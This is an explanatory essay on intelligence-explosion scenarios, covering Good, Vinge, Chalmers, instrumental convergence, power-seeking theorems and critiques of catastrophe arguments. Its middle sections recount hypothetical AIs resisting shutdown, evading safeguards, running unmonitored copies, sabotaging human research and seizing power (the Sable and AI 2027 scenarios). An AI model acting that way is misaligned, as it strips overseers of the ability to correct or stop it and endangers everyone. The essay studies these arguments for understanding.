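# Intelligence explosion: catastrophe, transcendent singularity, or neither

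## What the scenarios say and the argument they share

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which each generation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems speeds up the development of the next, so that capability rises far above human level in a short time. The driver is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The result would be superintelligence, a system that far outperforms the best humans in practically every intellectual task.

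Some writers think an intelligence explosion would end in human extinction or in people permanently losing control of their future. This is the catastrophe scenario, which popular accounts call the robot apocalypse. Others expect abundance, radically longer lives or a merging of people with machines. This is the transcendence scenario, popularly called the digital singularity. A third camp expects no explosion and thinks AI will either keep improving at a pace people can follow or stall. The first two camps largely agree about how an explosion would begin, and they take their account from a short passage by a British statistician.

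### From Good to Vinge

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could improve on the design again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

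Most of the paper presents a theory of how assemblies of neurons store meaning, but Good already expressed both hope and fear in the few pages on the machine's value. He opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Someone had estimated the economist J. M. Keynes's value to the world at no less than £100,000 million, and Good thought a million times that might not be extravagant for the machine, though he admitted that "the sign is uncertain". He thought the human race might become redundant or might survive indefinitely.

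Good also answered an objection that still comes up. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine with the intelligence of a man, since people can already make human brains by having children. Good accepted the economic point but replied that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human ability could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He did not derive the factor of two, and the whole step from human level to beyond it rests on a guess of this kind.

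The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In mathematics it means a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for instance by going to infinity. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend and colleague, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. He wrote that this progress appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. His one-sentence recollection does not mention machines smarter than people.

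Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to Good's argument. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) noted that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection works, but humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster still would have a comparable advantage over humans, and they would use some of that speed to make even more intelligent minds, on an even shorter time scale. Vinge considered four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very intimate links between people and computers,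 and biological improvements to the human brain.

Vinge thought that Good had identified the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not followed up its most disturbing consequences. In his view, a machine of the kind Good described would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also did not believe that people could keep it locked up. He imagined a person confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. The thought experiment makes a good case that speed alone would be a large advantage. It also assumes that the prisoner wants to get out, which is natural for a human but needs a separate argument for a machine.

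### Three meanings of "singularity"

By the 2000s people were using the word "singularity" for several different ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the main writers on the risks of advanced AI, separated three of them in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog.

Accelerating change is the idea that technology speeds up its own progress, so people who expect change to continue at the pace they have known will underestimate it. In the strong form of this idea, progress follows smooth curves that forecasters can use to predict the dates of new inventions fairly precisely. Yudkowsky's leading example of an advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The "event horizon", which Yudkowsky attributes to Vinge, is a limit to prediction. To know what a mind smarter than yours will do, you would have to be at least that smart, just as you would have to play chess as well as the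 program Deep Blue to know its next move. The intelligence explosion, which is Good's idea and Yudkowsky's own, is a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology that improves intelligence.

The three ideas support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong ones. Anyone who extends today's curve of computing progress to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what the event horizon makes unpredictable. They are also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after faster minds take it over. Vinge's essay combines two of the ideas, taking its runaway from Good and adding the limit to prediction.

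In the strong form of the explosion, which Yudkowsky compared to a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. At an average of 1.1, the process would keep growing until something else stopped it, whereas at 0.9 it would die out after about ten improvements, counting the first.

The singularity can also be read literally, as a definite date at which speed or intelligence becomes infinite. Suppose human-level AIs design computer chips, and chip speed doubles for every two years of work as the designers experience time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. Physics rules out infinite speed or intelligence. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this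 kind of acceleration a "speed explosion" and points out that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since machines might get faster without getting smarter, or the reverse. He takes Good's mechanism to be the core sense of "singularity", whether or not anything becomes infinite.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers is a philosopher of mind, and his aim was to lay the argument out so that an opponent would have to choose which step to reject. He uses three labels. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which is superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then goes:

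1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage or a decision to stop. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. These time spans are far looser than the predictions of Good, who expected his machine within the twentieth century, and Vinge, who gave a range of 2005 to 2030.

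Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. Several well-known critics deny that a computer could think or understand. Chalmers sets much of this dispute aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world even if it had no inner life. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) take the same approach, noting that chess programs pursue their goals effectively whether or not they are conscious.

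The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation (a neuron-by-neuron simulation) has a similar limit, because past a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Ordinary programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution seem extendible, because engineers routinely improve them. So if people reach AI by one of those routes, they should reach AI+ soon afterwards. If they reach it by emulation instead, Chalmers expects the emulated brains to help find an extendible method. This supplies the reason that Good's "double the cost" remark lacked. An opponent has to claim that humans happen to be at or near a limit, either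 on intelligence or on the ability to create it. Chalmers finds that possible but not very plausible.

The explosion depends on the third premise, which is the part of the argument most open to challenge. Its main assumption is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Let δ be the ratio of the first AI+'s intelligence to its creator's. If every later system exceeds its own creator by at least the same ratio, the nth system is at least δⁿ times as intelligent as the first AI+'s creator. With δ = 1.1, a gain of 10% per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. Chalmers expects the generations to pass quickly because AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

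All of this depends on the ratio holding up. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with a gain of 10% that leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence then never rises more than about 21% above its starting level, however many generations follow. The explosive sequence also starts with a 10% gain, so an observer who saw only the first step could not tell which sequence was under way.

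Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this sort, but he leans towards proportionality. He argues that small differences between people can make enormous differences to what they design. Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. The example shows that ability matters a lot at a given moment, but it is little evidence on the disputed question of whether each further improvement is harder to find than the last. As a fallback, Chalmers argues that the thesis need hold only for some type of system, and only for enough steps to reach superintelligence. He adds that if the gains in intelligence do shrink, a modest gain combined with a large gain in speed would still produce some of the same effects. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered 26 commentaries on his article and was mildly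 disappointed that none had concentrated on this thesis. The philosopher David Thorstad has since attacked the premises in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

Another objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity that machines could have more of. Chalmers takes this seriously and rebuilds the argument without the word. The new version needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at making systems with still more of it. He suggests programming ability. If that capacity explodes, so will any others that increase with it, but whether a given capacity does so is a separate question for each one. Chalmers thinks the link is more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

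He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. People may stop wanting to build such systems, or may act to prevent others from building them. The machines may also decline to build successors, perhaps because they see that successors are not in their interest. Good had come across this last worry in a science fiction story about a machine that refused to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He replied that the machine could gradually improve itself instead, but this works only if the machine does not mind changing beyond recognition.

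### Where the scenarios part

Chalmers quotes Good's famous passage but stops one clause before the condition about docility. The omission doesn't affect his argument, which concerns only whether machines will far outstrip people. What they would then do is a separate question, and Good had distinguished the two before 1965. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) imagined using a $100 million machine to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would no longer have to work. Whether this led to Utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. That task is now called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or humanity intend.

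Two questions, then, generate the main outcomes.

| | The systems serve human ends | The systems do not serve human ends |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement runs away | Transcendence scenario: abundance, radical life extension, merging with machines | Catastrophe scenario: extinction or permanent loss of control |
| Improvement does not run away | Gradual progress, with AI as a powerful but ordinary technology | Gradual harm, with more time to notice and respond |

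Both scenarios in the top row depend on Chalmers's three premises or something close to them. Refuting the premises would remove both scenarios, but establishing them does not by itself give a reason to prefer either one. Vinge, for example, accepts the runaway and describes both outcomes. At worst, humans go extinct or, more frightening to him, human-like minds survive as components of larger ones. At best, humans become their own successors and live as long as the universe allows. He also describes the bottom row, in which engineers fail to automate the design of ever more complex chips and progress in hardware levels off. This would happen if the brain's hardware turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers supposed, or if the philosophical critics of thinking machines were right. He thought people would probably remember the period as a golden age, though it would also be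 an end of progress.

The columns are less sharply divided than the rows. Chalmers points out that replacing humanity altogether with nonhuman minds would plausibly be bad for humans, yet some philosophers might count it as good from a neutral standpoint. The phrase "human ends" also doesn't specify which humans. Chalmers mentions a "singularity bomb", which would serve its designers' ends perfectly because they want it to destroy the planet or a particular population, and to build smarter successors with the same values until one succeeds.

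The serious argument for catastrophe is that a machine could endanger people just by being indifferent to them. People need scarce resources to survive, and the Singularity Institute, a research group on AI risk, argued that a machine may have other uses for those resources. The argument doesn't depend on resentment or a wish to rule, which are the usual motives for robot revolts in fiction from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) onward.

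## The case that self-improving AI ends in catastrophe

The usual case for catastrophe adds four claims to the argument for an explosion. A very intelligent system can have almost any goal. Most goals give such a system reasons to gather resources and stay switched on. Training does not reliably produce the goals that designers intend. And an explosion leaves people no time to find the mistake and correct it. If all four hold, machines could kill everyone or take permanent control without any ill will. When writers on the subject say that an AI "wants" something, they mean only that it acts as if it did, much as a chess program acts as if it wanted to win.

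### Intelligence without human values

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the first claim the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and such skill can serve any end. His examples of final goals are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating decimals of pi forever and making as many paperclips as possible.

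Bostrom argues that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still not see that making paperclips isn't worth the trouble. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be superb at planning. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully grasped them, a machine might lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still be very good at achieving its goals. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of this claim, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe, both as idealised mathematical agents and as physically possible ones.

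The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it does not make it easy to give a superintelligence a goal of your choosing, and it also leaves open which goals a particular way of building AI will tend to produce. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to picturing machines as psychopaths, and doubts that intelligence and decency are so separate in practice. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who lead the pessimistic camp, respond to this kind of hope in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined does not necessarily become kinder, and that even the killer has most of the motives other people have, whereas an AI by default has none of them. That default may not hold for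 today's language models, which learn from an enormous body of human writing and might pick up some human motives along with the language. The orthogonality thesis alone cannot settle whether they do.

### Why a harmless goal is not enough

The second claim is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate reasons to survive, gain resources and keep its goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced systems of any design will have such tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteract them. In a 2008 talk on the paper, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot, which he thought would behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". A robot that values only chess has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then play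 no more chess. More computers would help it play better, and its goal gives it no reason not to take other people's.

Bostrom listed five things that are useful for a wide range of goals: survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He disliked calling these "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge. People with all sorts of aims have reason to file a tax return, he pointed out, but nobody has a drive to do it. Even an agent with a modest goal might keep seeking resources. Suppose an AI has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use further resources to keep checking the count. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the AI gives up nothing it values by checking, it has no reason to stop.

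The argument depends heavily on an agent's technology and rivals. Bostrom allows that an agent without efficient technology may gain too little from expanding to justify the resources it would use, and that competition from equally powerful agents complicates the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. His boldest conclusions concern a "singleton", a single agent with no serious opposition. An intelligence explosion matters to the argument partly because it could put one system in that position. Until then, an AI whose only goal is to calculate pi might cooperate with people as long as doing so helped it calculate more digits, so its good behaviour while weak would be little evidence of how it would act once it no longer needed them.

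In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to formalize part of this argument. They studied agents that move between the states of a model world and act optimally for a reward function, a rule that scores each state. In a simple case, the agent can either shut down or keep nine other outcomes within reach. If the scores for shutdown and the nine other outcomes are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is optimal for only one reward function in ten. The general theorems rest on symmetries of this kind. Because staying on keeps more options open, the best option for most reward functions is one that shutdown would rule out.

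The theorems show less than people often claim. They describe optimal agents and count across all possible reward functions, whereas real training produces imperfect agents and does not pick their goals at random. Turner himself has since warned against treating the result as evidence about trained systems. Thorstad, in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, argues that such results fall well short of establishing that AI would disempower humanity. In the example above, the agent avoids an off switch, but the model contains no people for it to harm. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli addressed part of the criticism by extending the results beyond optimal agents to many other ways of making decisions. The extended results still count across possible targets, so they do not identify which ones training would select.

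J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that leave more options open later. He did not find a general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the biases support a prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* makes a more basic objection. It argues that Bostrom's case needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two main accounts supports the conclusion that AI would be dangerous.

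Even the claim that an agent would preserve its goals is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to do so. They reason that once an agent has dropped a goal, it no longer has the goal that the change would frustrate. A defender can answer that the agent still has the goal beforehand, when it can foresee the change and take steps to prevent it. This seems right for an agent that plans ahead, but goal preservation then depends on how the agent plans and does not follow from rationality alone.

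Defenders can also say that randomly chosen desires are irrelevant, because companies don't choose at random. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the successor to the Singularity Institute, argues in *The Problem* that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Customers will pay for systems that finish long projects despite obstacles, and people who try to change or stop a project are obstacles. This argument is better than the one the theorems provide, but it relies on a prediction about what commercial training will produce, which can't be derived mathematically.

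Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the possibility that AIs will want power, but not enough to seek human extinction. States pursue power too, yet they don't obliterate every competitor, partly because they may care at least a little about people who live elsewhere. A superintelligence that cared a little about people might also leave them alone, particularly if sparing them required giving up almost nothing. Pessimists think it would not care even that much, because of the way developers make these systems.

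### Goals that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus's (2025) review of their book, explains that engineers set up an arrangement of billions of numbers and let an optimisation procedure adjust them using trillions of words. The final numbers determine what the system does, but nobody can tell from them why it does it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

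MIRI divides the resulting problem in two. Outer alignment means choosing the right goal for training to reward. Inner alignment means getting any particular goal, even a poor one, into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem, because choosing the right goal only helps if developers can get the goal they choose into the system.

Its main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection in effect trained humans only to spread their genes, but humans came to care about food, sex and much else. A taste for sweet and fatty food was once a good guide to nutrition, but it now leads people to junk food. The pessimists expect an AI's goals to diverge in the same way from what it was trained for, once it is powerful enough to reshape its surroundings.

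Researchers have seen small versions of this. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, a 2024 paper by the law professor Peter Salib, describes an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world. Each chest used up a key. The AI was rewarded only for opening chests, but training always had more chests than keys, so collecting every key was useful. When the researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one in training but not elsewhere, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In the experiment this wasted some time. The argument for catastrophe requires the same failure in a system that can plan around human opposition.

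Kraus points out large differences between evolution and AI development. Evolution had no engineers who could halt it, examine the results, set clever tests and change the procedure, and no company had to turn the results into a product that customers would buy and the law would allow. MIRI replies that tests measure behaviour, not the goals behind it. A system can give its developers the answers they want on an ethics test without sharing their values. If developers discard the systems whose thoughts look dangerous, they may be left with those whose dangerous thoughts don't show. Experiments on present models bear on how far this happens, and so on whether people can steer the process.

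Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a self-improving AI would correct its flaws, but would judge what counts as a flaw by the goals it already had. If it did not care about human welfare, it would not see that as a flaw. It might even remove good traits that it had gained in training. For instance, an AI with something like human curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation of what new information is worth.

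### No second attempt

MIRI thinks developers can't make superintelligence safe the way engineers normally make a technology safe, by learning from its failures, because some problems appear only in systems powerful enough to act on them. Developers would have to solve those problems on the "first critical try", because the system could prevent a second. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence combines three difficulties found in other fields: a space probe may reveal its defects only after launch, a nuclear reactor can go out of control faster than its operators can react, and a computer's defences have to withstand an intelligent opponent.

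The argument depends on a fairly sharp line between systems weak enough to study safely and systems strong enough to win. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect one. If capability rises in small steps, each generation of AI could help make the next one safe, and researchers would learn something at every step. An intelligence explosion would still include these small steps, but they could all happen within weeks, leaving people little chance to examine any of them.

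*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay written against the book, suggests that the AIs themselves could do the examining. Each system would only have to align a successor slightly more capable than itself, and might find another AI's mind easier to interpret than people do. But errors can build up along the chain. In Chalmers's example, intelligence grew a hundredfold over 49 generations. If each handover independently had a 99% chance of preserving the right goals, the chance that all 49 succeeded would be about 61%. Better checking would raise that figure, and it would be lower if early mistakes made later ones more likely.

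Yudkowsky and Soares also object to the first step. They argue that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too intelligent to trust, and that people cannot tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Kraus finds the second claim rather bold. It seems hard to rule out an AI that could help with alignment research but has neither the means nor the inclination to kill anyone.

### Sable and the race

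*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concludes that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. It illustrates this with a three-chapter scenario about Sable, an AI built in the near future by a company called Galvanic. Sable gets round its safeguards and secretly runs an unmonitored copy of itself. It gains influence over people and laboratories, and starts a pandemic that leaves humanity weakened. It improves itself into a full superintelligence only afterwards. It then develops technology far beyond anything people have, covers the planet with its own infrastructure and sends probes into space.

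In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose a slow and comprehensible version of the expansion. Galvanic could instead have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have skipped from its opening to its end. They consider this entirely plausible but left it out because readers would have found it less believable.

Kraus objects that the rest of the world in the story does not adapt to advances in AI. At the outset Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, yet Galvanic does no serious safety testing and no meaningful regulation exists. A plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. People could also have prevented many of Sable's successes, for example with better security at AI companies and laboratories, or by using cheap AI systems to monitor expensive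 ones for signs of trouble. The authors can reply that closing one route leaves others open, and that a superintelligence would find routes nobody has thought of. This reply is hard to refute, but it also means that the story's details add little evidence for the conclusion. Kelsey Piper, who agrees with about half of what the authors say, concluded in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that the book proves a fair bit less than it states.

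*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others released in April 2025, gives people a more active role. An American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, so that each model helps build the next, while a Chinese competitor follows a few months behind. In 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their latest model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee has to decide whether to keep using it, and the scenario splits according to what the committee decides.

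In the race ending, the committee decides to continue because stopping might give China the lead. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve its own goals instead of the company's. Superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. The new systems make themselves useful and win people's trust. Around 2030, when they no longer need people, they kill nearly everyone. In the other ending, the company slows down, returns to a model whose reasoning it can read, and keeps control. The authors have since revised their dates.

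Sable succeeds because nobody notices, whereas in the race ending of *AI 2027* people see the warning and carry on. *AI 2027* is therefore less open to the objection that people would notice the danger. But its outcome depends on a decision that could have gone the other way, so it gives less support to the view that catastrophe is nearly certain.

### Would a machine want a successor?

Agent-4's success in making Agent-5 serve its goals is a larger assumption than it looks. Salib argues that the case for catastrophe undermines the case for an intelligence explosion. If intelligence does not bring the right goals, and training does not reliably instil them, an AI that builds a smarter AI runs the same risk that people do. Its successor may have different goals and be able to impose them. An AI that understood this would have a strong reason not to build a smarter one.

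Unlike people, an AI could copy its own programmed objective straight into the new system, but Salib thinks this gains it very little. If the objective credits an AI only for the paperclips it makes itself, a copy with the same objective would compete with it for metal. The two could instead share a single objective, but an AI that has been through training may not care about its programmed objective at all. It might have come to value bending metal into paperclips, while its successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value that. The successor would make more paperclips but would be a disaster by the first AI's values. To pass on its real goals, the first AI would have to find them among billions of opaque numbers, which human researchers cannot do either. It would face the same difficulty if it rewrote its own code instead of building a separate machine.

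Salib argues that an AI's behavior will depend on the order in which it acquires three abilities: seeing the danger, improving AI and aligning what it builds. If it learns to align its successors before it can see the danger, it has no reason to pause and improves itself as fast as it can. If it sees the danger first, it stops until it has solved alignment. Salib thinks AIs will most likely see the danger, then become able to improve themselves, and only then solve alignment. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, far fewer can advance the state of the art in machine learning, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

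To those who think alignment might come early, he replies that if alignment is easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon themselves, since they can already improve AI.

Omohundro noticed the same danger in 2008: a system that accidentally altered its goals while improving itself might, by its original standards, behave badly for the rest of its existence. But he expected self-improving systems to study themselves very carefully before making changes, rather than give up on self-improvement. Gallow's results support Salib's view slightly more than Omohundro's, since they include a bias towards keeping one's present desires but no general bias towards self-improvement.

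Much depends on which improvements are safe for the AI's existing goals. An AI could run on faster chips or use more copies of itself without changing what it values, and one with a simple goal might be able to verify that a better algorithm still served it. Salib replies that copies with self-centred goals become rivals, and that a mind running thousands of times faster might develop different priorities. The first reply depends on the goals being self-centred, and the second is speculative. An AI that expected its developers to replace it might also prefer a risky successor to none.

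The more serious reply is that the AI may not be the one deciding whether to build better AIs. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* accepts much of Salib's reasoning but thinks it changes little, because companies will use capable AIs to build better ones, and in some ways already do. Salib grants that people could push AI past human level on their own, but suggests that AIs might coordinate to prevent it, even by sabotaging human research. An AI able to do that would already have escaped human control, so this possibility offers little reassurance.

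Catastrophe could also come before an intelligence explosion. The same commenter expects AI to be able to take over the world before it can build a more powerful AI that perfectly shares its values, and points out that events happen in this order in Sable's story. Salib's argument is therefore strongest against the scenario of a lone machine that secretly rewrites itself into a superintelligence. It is much weaker against the race in *AI 2027*, in which a company orders the improvements and an AI learns to align its successor as part of its job.

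### Putting a number on it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to turn disagreements of this kind into a probability. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first released in 2021) concerns systems with three features: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand how power over people and the world would help those plans. Carlsmith split the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so the product of the six is the probability that all of them hold.

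| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
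| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

None of the premises is that an intelligence explosion will happen. A fast one would affect the answer mainly through the fifth premise, by giving people less time to contain a system that had started to seek power. Disagreement matters most over the two 40% figures, since doubling both to 80% and keeping everything else the same would raise the final estimate from 5% to 21%.

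Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can understate a risk, because a cautious person lowers each estimate a little and the reductions compound. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by restating the argument with three premises, and again got about 5%. He did not think this check helped much, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. Using low estimates for every premise gave him about 1%, and using high estimates gave about 40%. The total also leaves out catastrophes that do not involve misaligned systems seeking power, such as people using obedient AI for terrible ends.

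In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Drawing on this change of mind in a 2023 essay, *Predictable Updating about AI Risk*, he argued that if you expect more capable systems to worry you more when they arrive, you should be more worried now. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at more than 90% if governments do not intervene aggressively, and Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

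## The case that self-improving AI ends in a transcendent singularity

In the best-known version of the hopeful case, people merge with the machines and share in everything the machines can do. In a newer, more modest version, people stay much as they are, but AI cures most of their diseases and makes them far richer.

### The law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil's case for the merger starts from a chart of computer prices. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he took 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and worked out how many calculations per second $1,000 would have bought. The points curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and roughly every year by 2001. His 2005 book *The Singularity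 Is Near* added many similar charts, including ones for computer memory, internet hosts and genetic data. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) extended the computing curve to 2023.

Kurzweil's main evidence that the growth will continue is that it has already continued through several changes of technology. His chart starts with the tabulators used in the 1890 US census and goes on to machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology follows an S-curve, in which growth is slow at first, then rapid, and levels off once engineers have exhausted the method. A new S-curve begins when they switch to another method. He expected engineers to run out of ways to shrink transistors on flat chips by 2019, and to continue the growth by building circuits in three dimensions.

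He explains the pattern with two feedback loops. Engineers use each generation of tools to design the next, and as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in improving it. In his simple model of these loops, V is the computing power that a dollar buys and W is the stock of knowledge about building computers. Kurzweil first assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, so W grows exponentially. He then adds that total spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially, and that W grows at a rate proportional to N × V, which makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially. The general solution he printed is wrong, since it reduces to an exponential in t², but his assumptions do give the double exponential he wanted. The curve he fitted to the twentieth century is 10^(6 × 3.4^(T/100) − 11) calculations per second for $1,000, where T is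 the number of years since 1900.

He also claimed that the pace of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Smooth doubling gives closer to 14,800. To reach 20,000, you have to count each whole decade at the pace reached at its end, or assume, as he also does, that the doubling time shrinks. Nobody has a unit for technical progress in general, so neither figure means much.

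### A curve with no singular point

Kurzweil predicted that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045, as Fortune (2026) notes. In his fitted formula, computing power per dollar doubles about every eight months in that year, compared with a little over fourteen months in 2000. That is very fast, but the curve never becomes infinite and does not change abruptly in 2045.

The curve also doesn't describe an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. The computers in the model help with design but never take it over, and growth speeds up only because people spend more money. A record of falling computing costs can't show what would happen if machines did the research themselves.

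Kevin Kelly made a related complaint in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*. On a chart with a linear scale, exponential growth seems to shoot straight up near the right-hand edge, wherever that edge is, so someone drawing the chart in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was happening then.

In his *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), Kurzweil agreed that the singularity is not a point of infinite growth. He meant the word to suggest the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is hard to see. But he argued that smooth growth can still have abrupt effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the same three doublings took it from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and everyone noticed. This is a good answer, because matching human intelligence could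 well be a threshold at which smooth growth has abrupt effects. But the date of that threshold then depends on facts about minds that can't be inferred from the shape of the curve.

Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the human population had grown faster than that over the long run, with annual growth rising from 0.001% to 0.01%, 0.1% and then 1%. He accepted that such acceleration must eventually hit limits. The open question for him was whether output could first grow by 10% or even 100% a year.

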